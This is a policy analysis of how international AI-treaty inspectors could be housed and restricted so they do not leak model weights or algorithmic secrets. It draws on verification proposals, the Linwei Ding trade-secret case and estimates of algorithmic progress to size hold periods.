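# Information security for international AI inspectors: onsite residence and communication restrictions

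## What AI inspectors would see and why it worries the states they visit

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would limit what states and the companies in them may build or run. It might ban training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation, or starting to train one without a licence. Verification means checking whether a state keeps to such rules. The host is the state that opens its sites and code to inspectors, together with its AI developers. The inspecting party is the state or international body that sends the inspectors and relies on their findings. In a treaty between two rivals, each state would be both host and inspecting party.

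An agreement is worth little to a state that keeps it if nobody can check whether the others do. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) says verification serves to detect violations, deter them, and let compliant states show that they are complying. It also says that states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of checking it, which took decades. It attributes the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of a verification protocol partly to the great powers, which doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. A government that expects AI to shift the military balance will see its situation as closer to the chemical weapons case and will want inspectors.

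After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement the next day calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). A dialogue is still far short of an arrangement for inspectors.

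### Counting chips and reading code

Developers make an AI model from data, algorithms and a great deal of computing on specialised chips. Of these, only the chips are physical objects that an inspector can count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of factories making the leading chips at fewer than twenty, so states could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, the building where they run.

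Inspectors can check a rule about how many chips a state has, and where, without reading anything secret. The host declares its data centres and registers their chips. Inspectors visit, check a random sample against the register, and leave cameras to confirm that nothing is moved between visits. Scher and Thiergart think this is technically possible today, given the political will. The host gives away little. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors who walk through a data centre with only their own senses to notice the building's layout, the stock of hardware and the cabling, which are what they were sent to look at. Militaries are a harder case, because they may not want a rival to know where their chips are.

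Inspectors can also check some rules about chip use from outside. A large training run links thousands of chips that constantly exchange updates to the model. Running a finished model, called inference, takes far fewer chips, and these need to send out little more than text. The host could therefore arrange its chips in pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. A pod could then serve a finished model but could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement with cameras and a look at the network equipment. Scher and Thiergart find this one of the more promising methods, but they warn that better techniques for training over slow links could defeat it, and that a tight limit might also block permitted uses such as video. Measuring electricity use is a weaker check, because a host could make training look like inference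 by running it at perhaps four-fifths of the normal speed, a slowdown that a state determined to cheat can tolerate.

These outside measurements show only whether a big training run is under way. Checking compliance with many rules also requires knowing whether the developer used a forbidden training method or forbidden data, and whether it ran the required safety tests on the same model that it later released. The same chips can do permitted and forbidden work, and at the level of the chip all of it is basic arithmetic. To tell them apart, someone or something has to examine the code, the logs of what the chips did, or the plan for a training run that has not started. The fullest of these records is the training transcript, which holds everything needed to repeat a run: the data, the settings and saved copies of the model along the way.

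Compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart call it, combines the counting and the reading. The host explains what its chips were doing, job by job, and inspectors confirm the explanations until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. The method does not cover chips that the host never declared, so the count has to come first, and states would keep using satellites and spies alongside any inspectors.

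Inspectors' reading exposes two kinds of secret, model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. An algorithmic secret is an unpublished idea or method that makes AI training or use cheaper or better, and it is often short enough to remember. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures where states need international verification, the code, weights and designs of models will be among the most sensitive information a government holds, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

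### What the main proposals ask of inspectors

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A state can use five of them alone, such as satellite imagery and the tracking of large payments. Two depend on features inside the chips. The other three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Inspections of developers would bring inspectors closest to the secrets. They would check that the developer runs authorised code and carries out its safety tests and safeguards properly. To do this, they could review code, read training transcripts and interview key staff, including about their security worries. A host could respond by hiding code or by moving the work to an organisation that never registered as an AI developer.

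Wasil and colleagues recognise that hosts will find this invasive. They propose limiting access so that inspectors can rule out an unauthorised training run without learning exactly what the developer is doing. That is the right aim, but it is hard to see how a person reading the code could meet it, since the lines that settle the question of compliance may sit next to the lines that contain the developer's best idea. They offer the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency as the closest precedent and add that AI inspections would deal more with software and computing than with physical material. That difference matters because an idea, unlike uranium, may leave with the inspector.

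Wasil and colleagues also describe continuous monitoring, in which inspectors are present at a data centre or chip factory at all times. This doesn't require inspectors to live on site, since they can work in shifts, sleep in a hotel and phone home when off duty. Wasil and colleagues set no rules about where the inspectors live or whom they may speak to.

Scher and Thiergart prefer methods that would check a host's computing without showing it to anyone, but these methods are not ready. One is to repeat parts of a declared job inside a data centre that both sides trust, which they expect to need one to five years of development. Another is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimate two to five years before this hardware could monitor workloads. Letting inspectors read the code needs no comparable research,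 so in their account it can substitute for the unfinished technology, but it puts the host's secrets at risk.

They work this out most fully for temporary access to code:

1. The host runs its usual, permitted jobs while an inspector reads the code and confirms what the jobs are.
2. The inspector records the power draw and network traffic of the chips during those jobs.
3. From these records the inspector builds a classifier, a program that recognises the same jobs by their readings alone.
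4. From then on the inspecting party watches only the readings. An inspector reads the code again if the readings drift or the host changes its main jobs.

The initial reading makes the rest credible. Without it, the classifier would have to judge unfamiliar software, and perhaps unfamiliar chips, while the host had every reason to disguise them. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that nobody knows how stable the readings stay over time, and that an inspector may struggle to confirm that the code on the screen is the code on the chips. The "temporary" access could also become almost permanent, because a developer that often rewrites its software would need the inspector back just as often, and the visits could add up over a year.

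The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, has drafted treaty text. *Article IX* of the draft deals with bans on certain kinds of AI research. Checking compliance means finding out what people are working on, which a count of chips will not show. The treaty's agency, the ISIA, could interview researchers and keep track of where they work. It could also place embedded auditors in selected high-risk organisations, for example in projects that are hard to tell apart from forbidden research. An auditor who works inside a laboratory for months will learn far more than a visiting inspector. The article's only provision on secrecy is that reports to the treaty's Executive Council should keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible.

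*Article X* covers challenge inspections, which the agency makes at short notice after a credible tip. A majority of the Executive Council must approve each one, and the host must then give access within 24 hours. No host has to accept more than 20 a year unless the Council changes the limit. Both the host and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the team. Its members must take "absolute care" with the host's sensitive information and pass on only what is pertinent to the treaty. During the 24 hours before access, officials may search people and vehicles that leave the site. The article does not provide for searching the inspectors when they leave, and it has no rules on where they stay or how they communicate, so secrecy depends on the inspectors keeping their duty. That may be enough for a visit of a few days by people the host has approved, but an auditor who has spent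 half a year with a developer's training code poses a different risk.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Harack and colleagues call the underlying problem the transparency-security trade-off. The inspecting party needs enough information to judge compliance, but the host wants to withhold information that bears on its national security. For example, inspectors who come to a military base to count nuclear weapons may also learn what the base can do and where it is vulnerable.

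In their analysis, the severity of the trade-off depends mainly on how sensitive the information is, how much the inspection reveals beyond compliance, and how much the inspecting party could find out without it. Sensitivity mattered in Iraq, where Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations inspectors because he feared that they would expose the workings of his security apparatus and that foreign powers would use the knowledge to attack his regime. Inspections for biological weapons would reveal far more than compliance. Offensive and defensive work are so hard to tell apart that inspectors would have to look deep into the civilian biotechnology industry, including its trade secrets, and this is one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification. If foreign intelligence services already know everything that an inspector might notice by accident, the inspection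 does the host no further harm.

Reading a frontier developer's code does badly on all of these counts. The code is highly sensitive, and the parts that prove compliance also show how the developer gets its results. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but not what it computes, so a rival without a very good spy would learn a lot from an inspector's visit. A host would have good reason to object to such inspections even if it had kept every rule, though a host that objects may have something to hide.

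Harack and colleagues think that workable compromises are likely for most of the agreements they study, because computers could do much of the checking. In confidential computing, both sides approve a test, and a protected chip runs it on data that neither side shows the other. Only the result comes out. But they see four uses for human assessors, their term for people who judge compliance from the information they are given. Assessors could fill in while automated tests are still immature, give a final overall judgement, look for errors in the automated results, and step in when a test raises an alarm or the inspecting party disputes a result. The inspecting party would find a person somewhat easier to trust than a purely automated check, but the host would find a person harder to trust, because an assessor's memory, unlike a computer's, cannot be verifiably wiped.

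### Inspectors who live onsite

Scher and Thiergart mention one solution to the memory problem in passing. In their notes on temporary code access, they say that the risk to the host's secrets could be acceptable with a neutral party or with a method that reveals nothing beyond the answer. Their example is "inspectors who live onsite and have limited communication with their home country". This November 2024 note appears to contain the earliest statement of the idea for AI. It does not specify how long the inspectors would stay, who would read their messages, or what would happen when they went home.

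Harack and colleagues discuss a similar idea in slightly more detail. After seeing sensitive material, assessors might accept a ban on working for any state or major AI company for a number of years, which they class as a moderate control. At the extreme, assessors might live and work for years in places cut off from outside networks, with the host checking the isolation. Harack and colleagues judge this unworkable in most scenarios and would keep it for a high-stakes dispute that the parties cannot settle in any other way, where a few people's discomfort might save an important agreement. Much of the difficulty seems to come from isolating people for years. If the secrets stopped being sensitive within months, the same arrangement would be much less of a burden on the assessors.

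Onsite residence requires inspectors to live at or beside the inspected site for a fixed tour and leave only under set conditions. Communication restrictions limit what inspectors may send or say to anyone outside, through which channel, and after what review. Neither measure protects much information alone. Inspectors who live at the site can still dictate a secret in a minute if they keep their telephones, and a censor who reviews every official message cannot stop inspectors from talking freely at home on weekends.

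A regime built from these rules can fail in two ways. First, the host's secrets can leak. The rival then gains what the host spent money and time to discover, and the host has strong reason to refuse the next team. Second, a true report of a violation can fail to reach the inspecting party, which then assumes the host is complying and keeps its own promises while the host breaks the agreement. Inspections also stop deterring violations, since a host that can block reports has little to fear from inspectors.

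Rules that stop inspectors from leaking a host's secrets tend to make it harder for them to report violations, and vice versa. Suppose an inspector finds a training run above the permitted size, and the proof is a log that also shows a new training method. Releasing the log would reveal the method, but a host allowed to withhold anything it calls secret could withhold the proof. Delaying the report by six months may protect every secret at the site, but the report may then come too late to stop the training run it describes. Harack and colleagues observe that the inspecting party will usually want its answer quickly, because the host may be breaking the rules in the meantime, while the host will often prefer to wait, because old information is safer to release.

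## Which secrets an inspector could carry out

An inspector can take a secret away from the site on a device or in their memory. A device here means anything that holds a record, including a camera, a memory card or a page of notes. Guards can find most devices with searches and scanners, and a ban on devices is mostly just an inconvenience for inspectors. But guards can't search a person's memory, so keeping a remembered secret at the site requires onsite residence and communication restrictions, which are a much heavier burden than a search at the gate. Whether the host needs these restrictions depends on which secrets the inspectors learn, how large those secrets are and whom a leak would hurt.

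### The kinds of secret at a site

Andrew Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a US government commission in April 2026 that China might want to steal model weights, algorithms, practical knowledge of training, chips, and details of unfixed software flaws that American AI companies have found (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). He was speaking only about Chinese theft from American companies, but a Chinese host would presumably fear losing much the same things. An inspector who reads logs and training plans could also come across training data, customers' data and signs of military or intelligence work.

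A leak of model weights would hurt the developer most directly. A rival that copied them would avoid paying for the research and the training run, and it could strip out the safeguards. Other states would also suffer if the agreement restricts who may build a dangerous model, because a leak through its own inspectors could give that model to a state forbidden to build one. Distillation, which means training a copy on another model's outputs, can capture part of a model's value without its weights. Lohn notes that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused China of it. Distillation takes far more output than a person could memorise, so an inspector would need a device for that as well.

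If algorithmic secrets leak, the developer loses its advantage over competitors and the host state loses some of its lead. An agreement that caps computing power would probably make such secrets more valuable, because better methods would be one of the few permitted ways to pull ahead. A leak could also weaken the agreement, since a state with a small stock of undeclared chips could do more with them.

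Some of what a developer knows is not written in its code. Lohn gives the example of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A thief with the designs would still struggle to build one, and keeping it running takes experience that teams of engineers have gained over decades. If AI training is partly like this, an embedded auditor could learn things from the engineers that are not in the code. But Lohn also observes that companies are now recording such experience digitally so that AI agents can use it. This practical knowledge once left a company only when its engineers did, but in digital form it would fit on a memory card.

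Training data and training recipes often appear together in a training transcript, but they differ greatly in size. The data may include text that the developer bought, licensed or paid experts to write, so a leak can harm the suppliers as well as the developer. A set of ten trillion words, at six bytes a word, fills 60 terabytes. The recipe specifies how much of each kind of data the developer used, in what order, and with what settings. A hundred settings at 20 characters each fill only 2 kilobytes. A rival that already has plenty of data might prefer the recipe.

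Customer data are different because the people at risk have no part in the dispute between the states. A data centre that runs a public chatbot handles medical questions, company plans and private confessions. Lohn describes a growing habit of recording every interaction for an AI assistant to use, including conversations that people would once have had only with a therapist or a spouse, and warns that a thief could use the recordings for coercion. A company would worry about losing a million such records, but an inspector could remember a single one, which might be all an intelligence service wanted if it concerned the right official.

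The next class covers the site's security arrangements and unpatched vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers can use until they are fixed. Knowledge of the guards' routine or the network's layout would help someone break in, which would harm the host. A leaked vulnerability threatens everyone who runs the affected software, perhaps including people in the inspecting party's own country. Lohn says AI companies have a backlog of thousands of newly found vulnerabilities, and that some affected systems are hard to shut down for repair. Insiders have stolen from companies that handle such secrets before. Peter Williams, a former executive of the defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to two counts of trade-secret theft. Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026) links his plea to American sanctions on people and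 firms that acquired and distributed harmful cyber tools.

Military and intelligence uses may take the fewest words to reveal. An inspector might learn from a job's name or the kind of data it uses that a model helps choose targets or read intercepted messages. Disclosure would harm the host's armed forces and intelligence sources, which might have to change how they work. An unreleased model's capabilities may be equally sensitive. When Lohn testified, outsiders could not test Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and he argued that China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. An inspector could learn much of this from one page of the developer's test results.

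### How much fits in a memory

Suppose a hidden channel out of the building carries 1 kilobit (1,000 bits) per second, about a fiftieth of the speed of a 1990s telephone modem. A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, has 8 trillion bits of weights at 8 bits per parameter, and sending them would take about 250 years. A 500-word description of a new training method comes to 24,000 bits, at six characters a word (counting the space) and 8 bits a character, and sending it would take 24 seconds.

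A storage device makes the weights much easier to carry out. Eight trillion bits is one terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, sold in shops. At 100 megabytes per second, an inspector with access to the files could fill the card in under three hours.

By some estimates, the brain has enough capacity to memorise the weights. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ for the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and similar estimates of memory capacity. But the article points out that such counts are a poor guide to what people remember, because the brain is highly redundant and not every synapse necessarily adds to its capacity.

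Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, instead based his estimate on people's performance, using measured rates at which they take information into long-term memory and lose it. The figure usually quoted from his work is about 2 bits retained per second. At that rate, an inspector who worked 100 eight-hour days (2.88 million seconds) would retain about 5.8 million bits. The weights are about 1.4 million times larger than that, but 5.8 million bits is enough for 240 descriptions of 500 words each.

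The rate is only an average, and a specialist trying to remember may do much better, but the conclusion still holds. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 200 bits of plain text per second. An inspector who read at that speed throughout the 100 days and forgot nothing would retain 576 million bits, still about 14,000 times too little for the weights. If the true rate were a hundredth of the quoted one, the inspector would retain about 58,000 bits, enough for two full descriptions.

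Counting characters also tends to overstate how much an inspector has to remember. A specialist who already knows how developers usually train models needs to remember only what this developer does differently, which may fit in one sentence. Exact numbers are harder to remember because a long list of settings has no logical thread, but the inspector could memorise the few that matter most and let colleagues at home find the rest by experiment.

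### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI secrets by an insider is Linwei Ding's. Google hired Ding in 2019 as a software engineer for its AI data centres, and a grand jury indicted him in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the indictment alleged that he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and had uploaded more than 500 by May 2023. He allegedly copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them. Google's data loss prevention systems, which should have caught confidential material leaving the network, did not detect this. He also allegedly had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China.

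A second indictment, in February 2025, raised the charges to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, the more serious crime of stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the trial evidence. Ding took more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets about Google's own AI chips, the software that lets chips communicate, the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. While still at Google, he was setting up an AI company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned in December 2023. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026.

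On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions and acquitted Ding on those counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that the evidence "merely suggested" that Ding had come to intend to profit from the Chinese government, with no sign that he meant to give it the secrets. The theft convictions stood, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

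Ding copied the documents even though he had worked on these systems for years and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products. Fox Business' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* reports the government's figure of roughly 14,000 pages for everything he transferred. At 500 words a page, excluding drawings, that is about 336 million bits, nearly sixty times what an inspector would retain from 100 days at Landauer's rate. On a computer it takes up 42 megabytes, less than many short videos. Detailed engineering documents of this kind are too long to memorise but very easy to copy.

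Insiders can also steal secrets by remembering them, but theft by copying will appear in court much more often because it leaves records. Investigators could find the records of Ding's uploads, and a jury could examine them. An engineer who resigns and explains ten good ideas from memory to a new employer leaves no such records. The prosecution also did not have to show that Ding needed the files. He may have copied them because that was easier than rebuilding the designs from memory.

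A host can restrict an inspector's devices more tightly than an engineer's. Ding needed a work laptop, a network connection and about a year in which nobody noticed. An engineer cannot work without the laptop and the connection, but an inspector can leave every device at the door and read code on the host's screen, in a room with no outside network. That would be safer than letting inspectors keep their own laptops and relying on software to recognise secret files, since Ding allegedly got past such software by changing the files' format. Guards would also have to look for handwritten notes, because a few sheets of paper could hold ten thousand words, enough for 20 descriptions of 500 words each, without the errors of memory.

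### What a ban on devices would protect

A ban on devices, if the guards enforce it well, protects the weights, the training data, bulk customer records and long engineering documents. None of these would by itself justify confining inspectors to the site. A ban does almost nothing to protect an algorithmic secret, a training recipe, a fact about one customer, a vulnerability, a weakness in the site's security or a military use. Once an inspector knows one of these, only controlling the inspector can prevent a leak.

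Small secrets can also help someone steal large ones. A 20-character password is 160 bits. An inspector who remembers it, or a flaw in the host's network, could pass it to hackers, who could then steal the weights without anyone carrying a device out of the site. A ban on devices therefore protects the weights only if the host also guards what inspectors learn about its security. The host can change its passwords when a team leaves, but it cannot quickly change the layout of a building or replace an old system with a known weakness.

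An inspector could memorize a customer's name or the purpose of a military job, but this information is rarely needed to judge whether a training run was too large, so the host can often hide it without blocking the inspection. Algorithmic secrets and recipes are harder to hide because they are in the code and plans that inspectors come to read. The case for onsite residence and communication restrictions rests mainly on protecting these, and it is stronger the longer they stay valuable and the less likely a rival is to learn them another way.

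The table gives an example of each kind of secret, with its size as plain text or stored numbers and how long it would take to send at 1 kilobit per second.

| Secret | Whom a leak harms | Example and size | Time to send | Can a person remember it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developer, host state, and others if the model is dangerous | One trillion parameters: 8 trillion bits | About 250 years | No; a device ban protects them |
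| Training data | Developer and its suppliers | Ten trillion words: 480 trillion bits | About 15,000 years | No, apart from samples; a device ban protects the bulk |
| Engineering documents | Developer and host state | 14,000 pages: 336 million bits | About 4 days | Only the main ideas; a device ban protects the detail |
| Algorithmic secrets | Developer and host state | 500 words: 24,000 bits | 24 seconds | Yes; only control of the person protects them |
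| Training recipes | Developer and host state | 100 settings: 16,000 bits | 16 seconds | Yes, at least the main settings; needs control of the person |
| Customer data | Customers and people they mention | One conversation of 1,000 words: 48,000 bits | 48 seconds | The key facts, yes, but not bulk records; needs both kinds of control |
| Security arrangements and vulnerabilities | Host, and all users of the flawed software | 100 words on one flaw: 4,800 bits | About 5 seconds | Yes; needs control of the person |
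| Military or intelligence uses | Host's armed forces and intelligence sources | One sentence of 20 words: 960 bits | About 1 second | Yes; needs control of the person |

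## How quickly AI secrets lose their value

An inspector may remember an algorithmic secret or a training recipe for life, but the host needs to guard it only while a rival would gain from learning it, which may not be long. Developers release new models every few months and keep finding cheaper ways to train them, so a method that gives one company an edge this year could be common knowledge next year. If so, inspectors could accept restrictions for a hold period of some months after they last see sensitive material, then go home and speak freely.

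How long the hold should last depends on the secret's sensitive lifetime, which is the time until a rival would have had the secret, or something better, even without the leak. The numbers used to argue for short holds come from researchers' measurements of how fast AI training gets cheaper and how far some developers trail others, but neither measures how long a particular secret lasts.

### How fast training gets cheaper

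Researchers usually measure progress in AI methods by the computing power, or compute, needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. If the requirement falls to a third within a year, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fits a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. Across the ten best versions of the statistical model, the median time for the requirement to halve was 7.8 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

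Later reviews still rely on this result. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with an interval from 4.5 to 14.3. This is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to 3. The paper reports similar rates elsewhere. The compute needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halves every nine months, and better methods cut the cost of running open models at a fixed score about threefold each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a gain of 2 to 6 times a year, but it takes this range from a 2024 study and adds no new measurement.

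Data that end in 2023 cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers have since gained much from post-training, which includes training models to reason before they answer. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), most of them at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used newer models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability, then compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share the same methods and data and differ only in compute, so comparing them shows how much ability compute alone adds. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 units of ability. Among the most capable models, ability grew by 0.297 units a year more than compute could explain. Better methods therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by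 e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The estimate depends heavily on the model family used. Llama 2 gives 4× a year, Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, they got about 9× a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly others can reach a level of ability with less compute once somebody has reached it. For each level, the author drew a trend line through the models that had set a new record for low training compute. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average using the author's own weights fell about 60-fold. Overall, the author expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

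Some of those lines rest on only two or three models, and their slopes range from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that the trend started from models such as Grok 3, whose developers had used extra compute to make up for poor methods. The author removed Grok 3 and one other model and still got a median of 16 times a year and an average of 44. The reader accepted this but thought the method still overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. Both agreed that 3 times a year is too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

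Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the estimates, whose error bars together span a factor of about 1.1 to 300 a year. The estimates are uncertain partly because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and because the usual statistical models wrongly assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. The writer, who had worked on some of these estimates, gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *The Closing Window* (2026), an August paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60.

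A host planning a hold period should probably use the lower rates of progress. Catch-up rates describe followers, which can train on the outputs of better models. The host has most reason to fear a rival close behind it, and that rival has fewer models ahead of it to learn from. The lower rates are also the cautious choice, because a stolen method saves a rival more months of work when progress is slow.

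### How far rivals trail

In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told a US House committee in April that China's best AI is about seven months behind America's, citing Epoch AI's calculation of the average lag since 2023. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson put open models, whose weights anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed models.

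A secret may stay sensitive for longer than these lags, because a developer can match a model's score without finding the method behind it. Chinese developers might match an American model after seven months and still not know how it was trained. Mahmood thinks that this is what happens. He argues that distillation from American models would naturally produce such a steady lag, whereas independent research hardly would. Anthropic has reported campaigns that drew more than 16 million exchanges from its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If Mahmood is right, Anthropic's training methods could stay secret long after a copy has caught up with its model. His inference isn't conclusive, since published research or a steady shortage of chips might also keep the lag constant, and he was making a case for stronger government action.

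The lag could also overstate how long a secret lasts. A rival may have found the method months ago but lack the chips to use it, or it may have already stolen the method. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a commentary in favor of placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies, argues that inspectors would change little because secrets already escape through job changes, company chat channels, bribed insiders and hackers. On that view, confining inspectors for a year would protect secrets the rival has already obtained.

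There is evidence that some advantages last longer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It separates the effects of compute, progress that all developers shared, and advantages that stayed with one developer. Shared progress raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the period, or about 3.5 times a year measured between their midpoints. Some developers were also up to 61 times more efficient than others. The paper concludes that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume.

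The 61-fold gap is between Microsoft and a group of small developers, and it may reflect good data and engineering as much as any method, so it does not measure the value of a single idea that could be stolen. DeepSeek's advantage over the same group was only 2.3-fold. These advantages also matter much less for the most capable models, where compute explains 80 to 90% of performance. They mostly let a developer match a larger model with a smaller one, which would still be useful to a state with few undeclared chips.

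A rival can sometimes catch up with little information, as the case of DeepSeek and OpenAI shows. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and within months DeepSeek seemed to have caught up while using less training compute. Epoch AI finds this unsurprising if efficiency improves severalfold each year, especially if DeepSeek also distilled OpenAI's models. Every competitor learned from the release that the approach worked. Competitors get no such hint about a method that the host has not yet used in public, so it may stay secret for longer, but an inspector who remembers none of the details could still give them the hint in one sentence.

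### What a leaked method would save a rival

A leak's value to a rival is its head start, meaning the months of its own progress that it saves. Suppose the leaked method makes training k times as efficient, and the rival's efficiency grows g times a year anyway. Without the leak, the rival would need T years to gain as much, where g^T = k. Taking logarithms gives:

T = ln k / ln g

If a method doubles efficiency (k = 2) and the rival's efficiency triples each year (g = 3), then T is 0.63 years, or 7.6 months. The table gives T in months for methods of different value and four of the rates above.

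| Gain from the leaked method | Progress of 3× a year | 6× a year | 16× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 times | 7.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 25 | 15 | 10 | 6.7 |

The head starts from different methods add up when the methods work together. Ten small tricks that each improve efficiency by 20% would together multiply it by 6.2, a head start of about 20 months if efficiency triples every year. An inspector who spends 100 days with the code could remember ten such tricks, so a host should not assume that a long tour reveals only enough to double efficiency.

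The formula leaves out the effort needed to apply a stolen method. Mahmood notes that this effort is often considerable for trade secrets, whereas stolen weights can be used immediately. The formula also leaves out the experiments that a leak would save a rival. Many ideas look good in small tests but fail in large training runs, and experiments use most of the compute at many leading developers. An inspector who told a rival which ideas had failed would save it some of that compute, even if none of the successful methods leaked.

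A hold period gives the rival time to find the method by itself. Assume that its chance of doing so is the same every month and that it takes m months on average. The chance that it still lacks the method after a hold of H months is then e^(−H/m), and if the inspector talks as soon as the hold ends:

expected head start = T × e^(−H/m)

With g = 3, m = 7 and H = 12, that chance is 18%, and the expected head start falls from 7.6 months to about 1.4. This is an average over the 82% of cases in which the leak gives the rival nothing new and the 18% in which it gives the full 7.6 months.

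The value of m, seven months, is an assumption. It is the gap between Chinese and American models, which, as the distillation argument shows, is not a discovery time. The same hold would leave an expected head start of 0.4 months if m were 4 months, 3.2 months if it were 14, and 4.6 months if it were 24. A host and an inspecting party that disagree about the right hold are therefore probably disagreeing about m, for which there is hardly any evidence.

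The constant monthly chance is also too simple. Some methods are obvious next steps that several teams will reach within weeks, while others need an unusual insight or a very expensive experiment. Methods still secret after a year will mostly be the difficult ones, so a second year of holding would remove less risk than the formula predicts. The formula also overstates the harm of a leak by treating the rival's gain as permanent. If the rival would have found the method in another three months, the leak only brings it forward by three months.

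### Old ideas that stay useful

A secret method loses its value only when the rival learns it or something better replaces it, so general progress alone does not make it worthless. A rival that has tripled its efficiency by other means can still double it with the stolen method if the methods are compatible. In the formula, T does not shrink as the secret ages, and a hold reduces only the chance that the rival still needs the secret. Fast progress makes each head start smaller, but it protects a particular secret only to the extent that it also speeds up rediscovery.

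The transformer, an AI model design that Google researchers published in 2017, still underlies nearly all leading language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains in efficiency to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on a logarithmic scale where each tenfold gain counts equally. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI puts the total gain in this study at over 20,000-fold, which makes the transformer's share about 1,250-fold. If Google had kept the transformer secret, a rival who learned of it would have saved more than six years of work, assuming efficiency otherwise tripled each year.

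That number is very uncertain, because the experiments used small models and the researchers extended the trend across five orders of magnitude of compute to reach the size of real ones. The secret also would not have lasted six years, since others would probably have found something similar. But the example shows how far a single idea can differ from the average, and the transformer's basic principle is short enough for a specialist to remember.

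The same experiments suggest that some methods become more valuable with time. The transformer's advantage over the older design was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. A rival that learned such a method would gain more from it each year as it bought more chips.

Epoch AI thinks that most of the measured progress may come from cleaner, better chosen or artificially generated training data instead of new algorithms. If so, an inspector could carry less of it out in memory, although they could still remember how the developer made the data. New ideas would also appear more slowly than the measured rate of progress implies. A rival might then improve threefold a year through better data and still take several years to find the host's best algorithm.

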